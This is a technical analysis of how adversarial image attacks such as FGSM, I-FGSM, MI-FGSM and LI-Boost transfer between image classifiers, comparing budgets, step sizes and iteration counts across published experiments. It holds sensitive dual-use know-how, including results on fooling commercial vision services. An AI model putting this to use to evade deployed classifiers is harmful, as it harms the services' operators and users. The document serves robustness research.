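Dong and colleagues covered a much wider range of budgets, from 1 to 40. They made adversarial images on Inception v3 with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM and tested them on ResNet-152, a network from a different design family. The success rates of all three attacks grew roughly linearly with ε, and MI-FGSM's grew fastest.

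On Inception v3 itself, both iterative attacks quickly reached 100% success as the budget grew and stayed there, but FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to FGSM's assumption that the decision boundary is linear across the whole perturbation, which becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found a plateau, with Inception v3's error rate under FGSM staying between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32.

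As ε grew, FGSM's success rate fell on its source model but rose on the target. An attacker who chose ε by source-model success at these budgets would therefore pick a value too small for transfer.

The two sweeps seem to show transfer growing at different rates. If transfer grew in a straight line from zero, the number of transferred images would double between budgets of 8 and 16, whereas the 2016 paper reports an increase of only "more than 20%". That figure is a lower bound, but it would be an odd way to describe a doubling. The difference probably comes largely from the targets. Two copies of Inception v3 are very similar, and transfer between similar models rises early, then slows as the easy images run out. ResNet-152 is less similar to Inception v3, and I-FGSM fooled it on only 16.2% of images at a budget of 16 in the paper's ten-step test, so its curve may still have been in the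 early, straight part.

The apparent growth also depends on which images are counted. The 2017 sample is filtered, so its curves start at zero. The 2016 count probably includes some images that the target would have misclassified at a budget of 0, which makes the growth look slower in relative terms.

### The number of steps grew with the budget

Dong and colleagues fixed the step size at 1 in this sweep, so the number of iterations grew in proportion to ε. An I-FGSM image at a budget of 40 therefore went through about four times as many steps as one at a budget of 10, and the curve shows the combined effect of the larger budget and the extra steps.

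Kurakin and colleagues had the same problem with their iterative attacks, which took twice as many steps at a budget of 16 as at 8. FGSM takes one step at any budget, and its transfer also increased by more than 20%, so the FGSM result is cleaner evidence that a larger budget raises transfer even without extra iterations.

In their standard settings, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, keep T at 10 iterations and set the step size α to ε/10, so a larger budget makes each step longer instead of adding steps.

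| Settings | Attack | Number of steps when ε doubles | Step size when ε doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | FGSM | Stays at 1 | Doubles |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Basic iterative | Doubles from 10 to 20 between ε = 8 and 16 | Stays at 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | I-FGSM, MI-FGSM | Doubles | Stays at 1 |
| Liu and Wang | MI-FGSM | Stays at 10 | Doubles |

To compare two budget curves, a reader needs to know whether and how α and T changed with the budget in each. If α stayed at 1 and T at 10, no pixel value could change by more than 10, so budgets of 16 and 40 would produce identical images. Fixing α and T at values large enough to reach the largest budget would avoid this, but at the smallest budgets the image would hit the limit after a step or two and stay there for the rest of the search.

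The extra steps in the budget sweep probably lowered I-FGSM's success rate, so raising the budget alone would probably have produced a steeper curve. When Dong and colleagues held the budget at 16 and raised the number of iterations from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell. MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high over the same range, so its curve in the budget sweep should be less distorted. These are inferences from at most 10 iterations, whereas the budget sweep went up to about 40.

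The smallest budget in the sweep supports this reading. At a budget of 1 and a step size of 1, one step uses the whole budget, so I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reduce to FGSM and the three curves must start at the same point. Every difference between them at larger budgets comes from how the iterative attacks use their additional steps.

An attacker doesn't have to take more steps at larger budgets. Dong and colleagues' targeted entry in the 2017 contest took fewer, running 40 iterations against two source models when the budget was below 8 and 20 iterations against five source models otherwise.

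### Random noise of the same size

Large random noise can make a classifier fail without a gradient, so some of the growth in a budget curve may come from damage to the image. A control for this would take little compute. It would shift every pixel value up or down by ε at random, measure how often the target misclassifies the resulting images, and plot that rate with the other curves. The sweeps by Kurakin and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Liu and Wang do not include this control.

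Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 on images with random noise of the same size and sign structure as FGSM's perturbations. On FGSM images with a budget of 16, it scored 32.7%, against 36.7% for a model with no such training. Training on one-step least-likely-class images raised the score to 72.2%. Training on noise evidently did not prepare the model for a gradient attack, which suggests that the two disturb the network in different ways. These results don't show how many mistakes noise alone would cause on an unseen model at each ε.

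That number probably depends on the perturbation budget. Mao and colleagues found that random changes of about 26 fooled commercial services at least as often as their best one-step attacks from ordinary ResNet sources. At budgets that large, a curve without a noise control gives little evidence about whether the perturbation's direction matters. Plain noise should matter much less at budgets of 4 or 8. The missing noise curve matters most in the upper part of the 2017 sweep, from roughly 25 to 40. In that range, FGSM failed more often on the model it was built for but kept gaining on ResNet-152, and one possible reason for the gain is damage to the image.

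### Pricing a better attack in units of budget

Because transfer rises with ε, a better attack and a larger budget can stand in for each other. Dong and colleagues made the point about their own method: to reach a given success rate on an unseen model, MI-FGSM needs a smaller perturbation than the other two attacks. If S_old(ε) and S_new(ε) are the success rates of an old and a new attack, the new one is worth the Δ that satisfies

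$$S_{old}(\epsilon + \Delta) = S_{new}(\epsilon)$$

On a plot of two budget curves, this is the horizontal gap between them. Papers usually report the vertical gap, in percentage points.

In the 2017 ten-step test at a budget of 16, FGSM images from Inception v3 fooled ResNet-152 on 25.3% of pictures, I-FGSM images on 16.2% and MI-FGSM images on 35.6%. If each attack's success rate rises in a straight line from zero, MI-FGSM gains about 2.2 points per unit of budget and would match FGSM's 25.3% at a budget of about 11, four or five units lower. I-FGSM would need a budget of about 25. Attacking three source models at once raised MI-FGSM's success on ResNet-152 to 69.6%, which the single-source line would reach only at a budget of about 31. By this estimate, adding two source models has the same effect as adding about 15 units of budget, far more than switching from FGSM to MI-FGSM. These rough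 estimates all depend on the straight-line assumption, and the sweep used a different step size from the ten-step test.

Liu and Wang measured a gain in this way directly. Their method, LI-Boost, is based on the observation that an adversarial perturbation often stops working when it is shifted by a few pixels relative to the image, whereas a photograph shifted by a few pixels is still easy to recognise. At each iteration, the method makes 30 copies of the perturbation, shifts each one randomly by up to 6 pixels in each direction, and adds it to the unshifted image. It then averages the 30 gradients and uses the average to take an ordinary MI-FGSM step.

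The LI-Boost experiments used adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 with budgets ε from 4/255 to 14/255, and averaged the success rate over nine undefended models. LI-Boost beat MI-FGSM at every budget, and its lead widened as ε grew. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, it also beat MI-FGSM with a budget 2/255 larger, so using LI-Boost had about the same effect as adding 2/255 to the budget.

The figure of 2 is better read as a minimum, because the tested budgets were two apart and the comparison with the neighbouring budget shows that the gain was equivalent to at least one step. The claim covers only the three middle budgets, and the gap was narrower at 4 and 6.

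The nine models include the source, ResNet-50, which inflates the percentages. At a budget of 16, where the same paper gives full results, the nine-model average is 35.6% for MI-FGSM and 47.8% with LI-Boost. For the other eight models, the averages are 28.2% and 41.6%. The horizontal gap between the curves is less affected. If both attacks fool the source nearly all the time at every budget, including it scales both curves by the same factor and raises them by about the same amount, so the gap barely changes.

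The 2/255 is also an average over undefended targets, so it can't be applied to a particular one. At a budget of 16, LI-Boost added 16.6 points on FasterNet, a convolutional network, and 8.6 on ViT, a vision transformer. On an adversarially trained model it added 0.6 points, from 33.7% to 34.3%. Where the old attack's transfer rate stays flat as the budget grows, LI-Boost's gain can't be expressed as an increase in budget, because no increase would produce the same improvement.

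LI-Boost saves perturbation budget but takes more computing time. It needs 300 gradients per picture, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM, and took 2.97 seconds instead of 0.37 on the same graphics card. MI-FGSM did no better on most targets when it ran for 300 iterations, so the extra computation isn't enough by itself.

### Testing at 4 instead of 16

Liu and Wang used a budget of 16 for their main results and added the sweep to check that the gain held at smaller budgets. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran all their untargeted ImageNet attacks at a budget of 4 and kept the usual 16 for targeted attacks, which are harder.

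Smaller budgets are worth testing partly because the strongest untargeted attacks are already close to the maximum success rate at a budget of 16. The table averages Liu and Wang's results over five undefended models that were not used as sources in either test. SID is a 2025 attack that computes its gradients on rearranged and rescaled copies of the image.

| Attack at ε = 16 | Source models | Without LI-Boost | With LI-Boost | Gain in points |
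|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 20.9% | 34.1% | 13.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 4 | 59.2% | 76.4% | 17.2 |
| SID | 1 | 83.8% | 91.6% | 7.8 |
| SID | 4 | 97.3% | 97.6% | 0.3 |

LI-Boost adds 7.8 points to SID's success rate with one source model but almost nothing with four, because SID with four sources already fools the five models about 97% of the time. Experiments at a budget of 16 therefore can't show whether LI-Boost would still help if there were room for improvement. There should be room at 4 or 8, and there is room even at 16 on adversarially trained targets. SID with four sources reached only 55.2% on the one where LI-Boost had barely improved MI-FGSM.

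Zheng and colleagues' own attack, DRAP, searches for flat minima, meaning adversarial images whose near neighbours also fool the source models. Such images should also fool a slightly different model. Before each update, DRAP shifts the image in the direction that most weakens it on one source model and computes the gradient there. The team compared DRAP with 23 other attacks on the 1,000 contest images. These are the average success rates of four of the attacks at a budget of 4, against undefended convolutional networks and against undefended transformers and related models.

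| Attack at ε = 4 | Steps | Convolutional networks | Transformers and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 200 | 40.4% | 13.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 55.1% | 23.2% |
| SIA | 200 | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| DRAP | 200 | 80.3% | 42.6% |

SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image before computing each gradient, transfers slightly better than DRAP on both groups. On convolutional networks, SIA beats I-FGSM by more than 40 points, and a budget of 16 shrinks gaps like this.

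These rates are high for so small a budget. Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM images, computed on three source models, fooled a fourth model between 69.6% and 87.9% of the time at a budget of 16. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM reached 55.1% with a quarter of that budget. They computed their images on five varied models, two of them adversarially trained, so better sources may have made up for part of the difference in budget. Their target models were also different and included some old networks that are easy to fool.

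DRAP used 200 source models, 40 saved during additional training of each of the five architectures, while the other attacks in the table used the five original models. The larger pool may explain some of DRAP's lead over I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

At a budget of 4, the choice of attack makes much less difference against adversarially trained targets. On one such network, WideResNet-101-2, I-FGSM succeeded on 17.0% of images and SIA on 17.7%, although SIA is twice as successful as I-FGSM on undefended convolutional networks. DRAP reached 26.8%. Much of the 17% may be images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, since I-FGSM and SIA score almost the same despite their different strengths.

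## Step size and how much of the budget an attack uses

Mao and colleagues' tests on commercial services suggested that FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks partly because it changed images more. At a budget of 16, I-FGSM can change an image only a third as much as FGSM does.

The realised perturbation size is the amount by which an attack has actually changed the image. A convenient measure is the L2 norm of the change divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values:

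$$s = \frac{\lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The quantity s is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, so it can be compared directly with ε. At a budget of 16, FGSM gives s slightly below 16 because pixel values near 0 or 255 cannot always change by the full 16 without leaving the valid range. No attack with that budget can exceed 16, and many fall far below it.

### One pixel under three attacks

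Suppose that the gradient sign for one pixel value repeats the pattern plus, plus, minus for 21 steps, and that the signs do not depend on the step size. The second assumption is untrue of a real network but keeps the arithmetic simple.

With α = ε/T, each step is 16/21, or about 0.76. Fourteen steps raise the pixel value and 7 lower it, so it ends 5.3 above where it started.

With α = 4, the perturbation peaks at 8, 12 and 16 in the first three rounds and ends those rounds at 4, 8 and 12. In every later round, the first plus step raises it to 16, clipping cancels the second, and the minus step returns it to 12, so it is at 12 after 21 steps.

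FGSM uses only the first sign and moves the pixel value by 16.

The value of 12 depends partly on when the attack stopped, since the pixel value was 16 one step earlier. If the pixels in a picture were at different points of the same cycle, two thirds would be at 16 and one third at 12, for a realised size of about 14.8.

When α = ε/T, the final change has a simple form. If a share q of the steps go in the more common direction, the pixel value ends at

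$$\epsilon(2q - 1)$$

With q = 2/3, that is a third of the budget, however many steps the attack takes. If the signs are random, the typical change is ε/√T, which is about 5 for ten steps and 1.6 for a hundred. With random signs, α = 4 and clipping, the change to a pixel value moves among the nine multiples of 4 from −16 to 16, and its typical size settles at about 10.

A larger fixed step enlarges the change even on pixels where the gradient has no steady direction. That part of the change resembles random noise, and there is no reason to expect it to help against another model as much as the steady part does. A step can also be too large. With α = 16, the example pixel would go to 16, stay there, and return to 0 in every round, so after 21 steps it would be back at 0.

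### Varying step size and iteration count separately

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied step size α and iteration count T independently to separate their effects, because the usual setting α = ε/T changes both together. They computed adversarial images on ResNet-50 at a budget of 16, using the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest.

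At a fixed step size, more iterations raised the transfer rate until it levelled off. At a fixed iteration count, a larger step also raised it, most strongly when there were few iterations. With enough iterations, I-FGSM overtook FGSM. The same pattern held when momentum or random changes to the input were added to the attack.

They also measured the L2 norm of the perturbation as the attack ran. Within I-FGSM, the norm and the transfer rate had a high positive correlation, and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) behaved similarly. The norm would rise with step size because larger steps can move a pixel further, as with the example pixel, which moves by 8 after 20 steps of size 1 and by 16 after 20 steps of size 4. The 2016 tables that gave FGSM its reputation used 20 steps of size 1.

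The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because other things grow along with the norm as an attack proceeds. The loss on the source model rises, and the image moves further from the point where the first gradient was taken. Anything that grows with the iteration count will correlate with transfer in such a plot. Zhang, Benz and colleagues accordingly claimed only that I-FGSM's smaller perturbation explains part of FGSM's lead, and they gave a good reason why it can't explain all of it. If the norm alone decided transfer, I-FGSM could never beat FGSM, whose norm is already close to the maximum. When I-FGSM pulls ahead with a norm no larger than FGSM's, its direction must be better suited to the target model.

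They also drew the stronger conclusion that I-FGSM overfits because T is too small, not too large. "Overfitting" seems the wrong word here. An attack that has taken four steps of size 1 has changed each pixel by at most 4, and that is a different problem from becoming too specific to its source model. Their sweeps show that a short run at a small step leaves part of the budget unused, but they don't rule out that extra steps can fit the source too closely.

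The team used α = 4 and T = 20 for their later tests. These are the untargeted success rates of plain I-FGSM at that setting. The sample includes some images that the classifiers mislabel even without an attack, which may raise the rates slightly.

| Target model | Source ResNet-50 | Source DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.4% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 85.2% | 75.3% |
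| VGG16 | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| Inception v3 | 34.8% | 45.7% |

Plain I-FGSM's 76.4% on VGG16 is higher than the 2016 and 2017 tables would lead a reader to expect. On Inception v3, the 34.8% from ResNet-50 is above I-FGSM's rate from ResNet-152 in Dong and colleagues' test, but only about level with FGSM's rate there. The comparison is rough because the source networks and images differ, but a better choice of α and T evidently does not make every target easy to attack.

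An earlier test also points to step size. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran I-FGSM for five steps of size 5 at a budget of 15, on 5,000 images that all their models labelled correctly. I-FGSM beat FGSM on 22 of 30 pairs of models. The table compares this test with the two best-known early tests. Its fifth column gives αT, the furthest a pixel value could move without clipping, divided by the budget.

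| Test | ε | α | T | αT/ε | Pairs on which I-FGSM transferred better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.0 | 2 of 24 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 0 of 12 |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 22 of 30 |

The three tests used different networks, so the table can't prove that the last column follows from the one before it. Wu and colleagues didn't attribute their results to step size. They thought the better method depends on how similar the two models are, and their eight exceptions partly support this. With the same α and T, I-FGSM lost to FGSM on every transfer from a VGG network to a ResNet or DenseNet, by about 5 points on average, but won by an average of 13 points when the source was a ResNet or DenseNet. Between the two VGG networks, I-FGSM won by about 30 points. A longer step therefore doesn't guarantee that I-FGSM transfers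 better. But Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that transfer changed when they varied α on a fixed pair of models, which model similarity can't explain.

### Three ways to draw an iteration curve

Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM transferred less well as T rose from 1 to 10, while Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that it transferred better as T rose. Both findings can be true because the two experiments raised T in different ways.

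One way to draw an iteration curve is to set α = ε/T and run a separate attack for each T. A second is to fix α, say at 4, and vary only T. The third is to run a single long attack, with α chosen for its full length, and test the image after every step. The table shows the perturbation of the plus-plus-minus pixel under each method, at a budget of 16.

| Steps taken | α = 16/T, separate runs | α fixed at 4 | One run of 21 steps, α = 16/21 |
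|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 5.3 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 5.3 | 12 | 5.3 |

In the first column, the change starts at the full budget, then drops and stays flat. In the second, it starts at a quarter of the budget, rises and levels off. In the third, it grows slowly and reaches its full size only at the last step. If transfer depended only on the actual size of the change, the three experiments would give a falling curve, a rising curve that flattens, and a steadily rising curve, all from the same attack at the same budget.

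Only the first design's curve includes FGSM. The second starts from a one-step attack with a budget of 4, and this small budget, rather than iteration, keeps its early transfer rates low. If α does not depend on the length of the run, the third design gives the same images as the second, because plain I-FGSM is deterministic and its fifth image is the same whether the attack stops there or continues. The images differ if α was set to ε/T for the full run. Halfway through such a run, no pixel value can have changed by more than ε/2, so the image is effectively from an attack with a smaller budget.

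*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) uses both of the first two designs. It introduced an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before some of its gradient steps. With α fixed at 1, adding iterations made the attack transfer better to unseen models. Shrinking α and setting the number of iterations to ε/α hardly changed the transfer rate.

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, used the first design to test seven iterative attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with VGG-16 as the source model and T from 1 to 20. They treat T = 1 as FGSM, which is correct only if the step size is ε/T. I-FGSM's average success rate against the other models fell as T rose. It was 36.1% at the common setting of ten steps and 51.6% at the best setting, which must therefore be at or close to one step.

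The fall in transfer rate should slow as T grows. Shi, Wang and Han (2019), in *Curls & Whey*, argued that when the step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the path of the attack converges to a smooth curve, so going from 50 steps to 51 changes the image very little. A falling iteration curve may therefore flatten out because the extra steps produce nearly the same image, not because the attack has stopped overfitting.

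Zhang, Yao and Wang also multiplied the usual step, ε/T, by factors from 0.8 to 1.2. At 0.8 and a budget of 16, no pixel value can move by more than 12.8, even if its gradient never changes sign. Several attacks with momentum improved with the larger steps, but PI-FGSM did worse when the step became too large. This range is narrow compared with the step that Zhang, Benz and colleagues preferred, α = 4 with T = 20, which is five times ε/T.

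In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), attacks with larger steps reached a high success rate in fewer iterations. The paper compared 10 iterations with 50 at ten step sizes, using attacks that add momentum and random image transformations. Running 50 iterations instead of 10 raised success on undefended models by 6.9% on average.

### A test that counts against size

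If I-FGSM with α = ε/T transfers poorly because reversals cancel its steps, an attack that takes one large step followed by small ones should transfer much better, since later reversals could not undo the first step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) tested schedules of this kind on ResNet-18, and Zhang, Yao and Wang tested them on VGG-16. These schedules had a different purpose, which was to give more weight to gradients near the original image, in the belief that those gradients transfer best.

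One schedule makes each step about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, and the steps add up to the budget ε. With ten steps and a budget of 16, the first step changes a pixel value by 10.1 and the other nine change it by at most 5.9 in total. Every pixel value with a non-zero first gradient therefore ends at least 4.2 from its starting value, unless it hits the 0 or 255 limit, whereas with equal steps it could end with no change. If the gradient signs are random, the typical change is about 10.9, compared with 5.1 for equal steps.

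By this arithmetic, the schedule roughly doubles the change on the pixels where equal steps waste budget, but it raised the success rate of plain I-FGSM on VGG-16 only from 36.1% to 37.8%. The best schedule reached 38.4%, and two did slightly worse than equal steps. On ResNet-18, four schedules added 2.7 to 3.0 points on average, but the attack was still less successful than both FGSM and few-iteration I-FGSM.

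The teams did not publish the realised sizes, so the doubling is inferred from the step lengths. If it is roughly right, size explains less of the gap between FGSM and ten-step I-FGSM than the sweeps on ResNet-50 suggest, at least when VGG-16 is the source. That would fit Wu and colleagues' result, in which FGSM kept its lead against longer steps only when the source was a VGG network.

Whatever the mechanism, default settings lower transfer rates. Zhang, Yao and Wang sent 100 adversarial images per attack to Google's vision service. Five attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average with the usual settings, and adjusting only their parameters raised that average by 11.6 percentage points.

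### Comparing attacks at the same realised size

In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) let each attack run far beyond any normal budget, then clipped the finished image to a chosen distance from the original. They ran FGSM with ε = 100 and I-FGSM for 100 steps of size 1. A pixel whose steps repeat plus, plus, minus moves by 33 after 99 steps, so clipping at 20 leaves a change of 20, the same as FGSM would produce.

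They tested attacks from VGG and Inception networks on about 500 images that five models all labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. The success rates are averages for each attack's strongest source model. The third attack is C&W, by Carlini and Wagner.

| Clipping limit | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
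| 50 | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The averages include the source model, which every attack fools easily, so they overstate transfer and shrink the differences between attacks. I-FGSM still leads by 7 to 10 points at limits of 20 and 30. Its perturbations can't be larger than FGSM's at those limits, so it must have found better directions. Unlike ordinary I-FGSM, the version tested here computed its later gradients at images far outside the final limit.

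Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, went further and separated the direction of a perturbation from its length altogether. They ran an attack on the source model, kept only the direction u of the change, and searched along that line for the shortest change that fools the target model:

$$x^{adv} = x + d\,u, \qquad d = \min\{\delta : f_t(x + \delta u) \neq y\}$$

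Here f_t is the target model's label, and they scale u so that d equals the realised size s defined above. Repeating this over many images gives the share that fool the target at any realised size, instead of a single success rate at one budget.

They applied this to 48 ImageNet classifiers and 100 images, with three attacks designed for transfer, including the input-diversity method. For each attack, the curves of success against realised size were almost the same whether they computed the direction with an ε of 4, 8 or 16. A larger budget therefore mainly makes the perturbation longer and does little to improve its direction, which suggests that much of the rise in the previous section's budget curves comes from the added length.

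That conclusion holds for three attacks built to transfer, which did not include plain I-FGSM. The method also favours transfer, because in practice an attacker would need several queries to the target to find d.

Maho and colleagues use the same idea to show how a success rate can mislead in the choice of a source model. Fooling a robust source model takes large changes, so adversarial images made on it will fool most weaker models even if the direction is poor. The gap between good and bad directions was large for one target, a small transformer-based network called CoatLite. An attacker with full access to the network fooled it on half the images with a realised size of 0.19, while an attacker who could only ask it for labels needed 9.7. With a source model picked at random, a transfer attack had almost an even chance of doing worse than the label-only attacker.

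### Attacks that stop near the boundary

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no budget to use up. It minimises a sum of two terms, which Su and colleagues give for targeted attacks. The untargeted form is

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \max\{Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\}$$

Z_i is the source model's logit for label i, y is the correct label, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the highest wrong-label logit rises relative to the correct label's logit, until the wrong label leads by κ (kappa), the confidence parameter. After that, the second term stays at −κ and only the first term affects the optimization.

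With κ = 0, the search does not push the image further once it crosses the source model's decision boundary, so the image ends up right beside that boundary. It may then fail to fool any other model whose boundary lies slightly further out. It may even fail on the source model, because saving it in an ordinary image file rounds every pixel value to a whole number, which Petrov and Hospedales note can restore the correct label.

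The pair of linear classifiers in the previous section shows how the confidence parameter κ affects transfer. The target's sum moved by a fifth as much as the source's, and each had to move by 3 to change the label. An attack that stops at the source's boundary moves the target's sum by 0.6. With confidence κ, the source's sum moves by 3 + κ and the target's by (3 + κ)/5, so the image fools the target once κ reaches 12. The change to the image is then five times as long as one that stops at the source's boundary. In this example, κ improves transfer only by lengthening the change, which a larger ε also does for FGSM.

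Real networks respond less neatly. When Su and colleagues raised κ, Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred only slightly better and stayed last in their ranking. EAD-L1, a variant that also penalises the sum of absolute changes, improved with κ too but stayed far behind I-FGSM. The comparison was uneven, though, because I-FGSM ran with very large budgets while the optimisation attacks minimised the size of the change. When Petrov and Hospedales ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 50 and a large learning rate before clipping, it stayed within two or three points of FGSM at every limit in the table. Liu and colleagues' optimisation images, which also had large changes, transferred well between two ResNets. Much of the method's poor reputation for transfer seems to come from the small size of the changes it makes.

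A high κ can also make the attack fail on the source model. Su and colleagues found that with κ = 40 the attack failed almost every time on one small MobileNet, even though that network was among the easiest to fool by other measures. They suggest this is because logits span a different range in every network, so a κ that is modest for one model can be impossible for another. Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured the logits of a different MobileNet on clean ImageNet photographs and found that they ran from about −8 to 17 on average, a range narrower than the lead of 40 that the attack required. Values of κ are therefore not comparable between source models, just as values of ε are not comparable between attacks.

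A boundary-seeking attack can still find a good direction. Maho and colleagues took directions from DeepFool and BP, two attacks that look for small changes, and extended them to the target's boundary. Both beat the input-diversity attack on images where a small change was enough to fool the target, but did much worse than it on images that needed a larger change.

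## Why more iterations can fit the source model too closely

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to one network's parameters, but they did not test the idea. Later papers have used "overfitting" loosely. An attack can transfer badly because it leaves most of its perturbation budget unused or because it has fit quirks of its source model, and only the second is overfitting.

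Let x_T be the image after T steps, J_s(x_T) the source model's loss on it, and S_t(T) the share of attacked images that the target model gets wrong. The attack overfits the source model if, beyond some iteration count T*, J_s(x_T) still rises on average while S_t(T) falls. If J_s(x_T) and S_t(T) both level off, the attack has converged rather than overfit. If S_t(T) falls because the perturbation shrank, the attack is leaving part of its budget unused.

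The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where it means that further training lowers a network's error on the training examples but raises its error on new ones. Dong and colleagues compare the adversarial image to the network, the source models to the training examples, and transfer to performance on new examples. By this analogy, an attacker with one source model is training on a single example.

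The success rate on the source model is a poor measure of how closely an attack fits that model, because it often reaches 100% within a few steps while the loss keeps growing. On 1,000 random test images, Tramèr and colleagues found that a one-step least-likely-class attack on an ordinary Inception v3 reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. (They write that it came "within 19% of the optimum loss", but they treat 7% on an adversarially trained copy as a worse result, so the figure must be the share reached.) Most of the attainable source loss therefore comes from the later steps, which may or may not help against another model.

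### A toy case with two directions

The following case is invented for illustration. A perturbation has only two components, d₁ and d₂, and its length may not exceed 1. The losses of the two models are

$$J_s = d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 + 2\,d_2^2, \qquad J_t = d_1$$

Both models are vulnerable to perturbations along d₁, but only the source model is vulnerable along d₂. Near the clean image, the vulnerability along d₂ has little effect because the loss rises five times as fast along d₁. Further from the clean image, the squared term in the loss dominates.

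One full step along the source gradient lands near (0.98, 0.20). The source loss there is 1.10 and the target loss is 0.98, almost the highest any allowed perturbation can give. The source loss reaches its maximum of 2.32 near (0.24, 0.97), where the target loss is only 0.24.

An attacker who takes small steps ends up near that maximum. In the table, each step adds 0.1 times the source gradient to the perturbation, and a projection shortens the result to length 1 if it is longer.

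| Steps | d₁ (equal to the target loss) | d₂ | Length | Source loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.32 |

The source loss rises at every step, while the target loss rises for eight steps and then falls. If the target model mislabels an image once its loss exceeds 0.65, this image fools it after seven, eight or nine steps, but not after fewer or more. The target loss falls because the perturbation is at its maximum length from the eighth step on, so each further increase in d₂ reduces d₁.

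If the attacker instead makes a separate run for each iteration count T and sets each step's length to 1/T, the target loss is 0.98 for one step, 0.92 for two, 0.80 for five and 0.74 for ten. It levels off at about 0.67. The perturbation's length also shrinks, but only from 1 to about 0.95. One iteration is best in this protocol, and the target loss does not rise at first as it does in the table.

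The example shows that overfitting can occur simply because the loss curves in a direction that doesn't affect the target model. It can't show how closely real networks resemble the example.

### The sweeps with plain I-FGSM

Dong and colleagues used I-FGSM to make adversarial images on Inception v3 with a budget of ε = 16 and between 1 and 10 iterations (T). Success on three unseen models gradually fell as T rose. The paper's algorithm sets the step size α to ε/T, but the paper doesn't restate this rule for the I-FGSM sweep. The shape of the curve suggests that the sweep used the same rule, because with α fixed at 1 or 1.6, the one-step image would have used at most a tenth of the budget and the curve would have started near zero.

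*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, the 2023 paper that also tried unequal steps, varied the number of steps T from 1 to 5 on ResNet-18, with ε = 16 and α = ε/T. The targets were three convolutional networks (ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). With two or more steps, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-18 on every image, but with four or more it transferred less well than FGSM. The paper doesn't claim this for two or three steps, and it later ranks I-FGSM with a few iterations alongside FGSM, ahead of its unequal-step attacks. On this source model, transfer may start to fall only after the first few steps.

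Both sweeps used the protocol in which a higher T tends to leave a smaller perturbation. A rough calculation can test whether that alone could produce the fall in success. It assumes that success on an unseen model is proportional to the perturbation's realised size, which fits the roughly straight budget curves that Dong and colleagues found. FGSM's realised size is about 16. The last column below gives the realised size at which size alone would explain I-FGSM's lower success.

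| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps | Size that would explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 12.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 12.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 10.2 |

Ten equal steps can easily shrink the change that much, since a pixel ends 10 away from its starting value only if more than 80% of its steps go in one direction. Dong and colleagues did not publish the actual sizes of the changes, so unused budget could explain the entire fall in transfer rates in their sweep.

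I-FGSM lost about a fifth of FGSM's success on Inception v4 and more than a third on ResNet-152, although each attack's altered images were the same for all three target models. The loss should be about equal across targets if the realised size of the perturbation explained it. The difference fits overfitting better, because overfitting would hurt most on the model least like the source, and ResNet-152 is the only target from outside the Inception family. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each percentage has a sampling error of a little over a point.

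### Direction and size come apart

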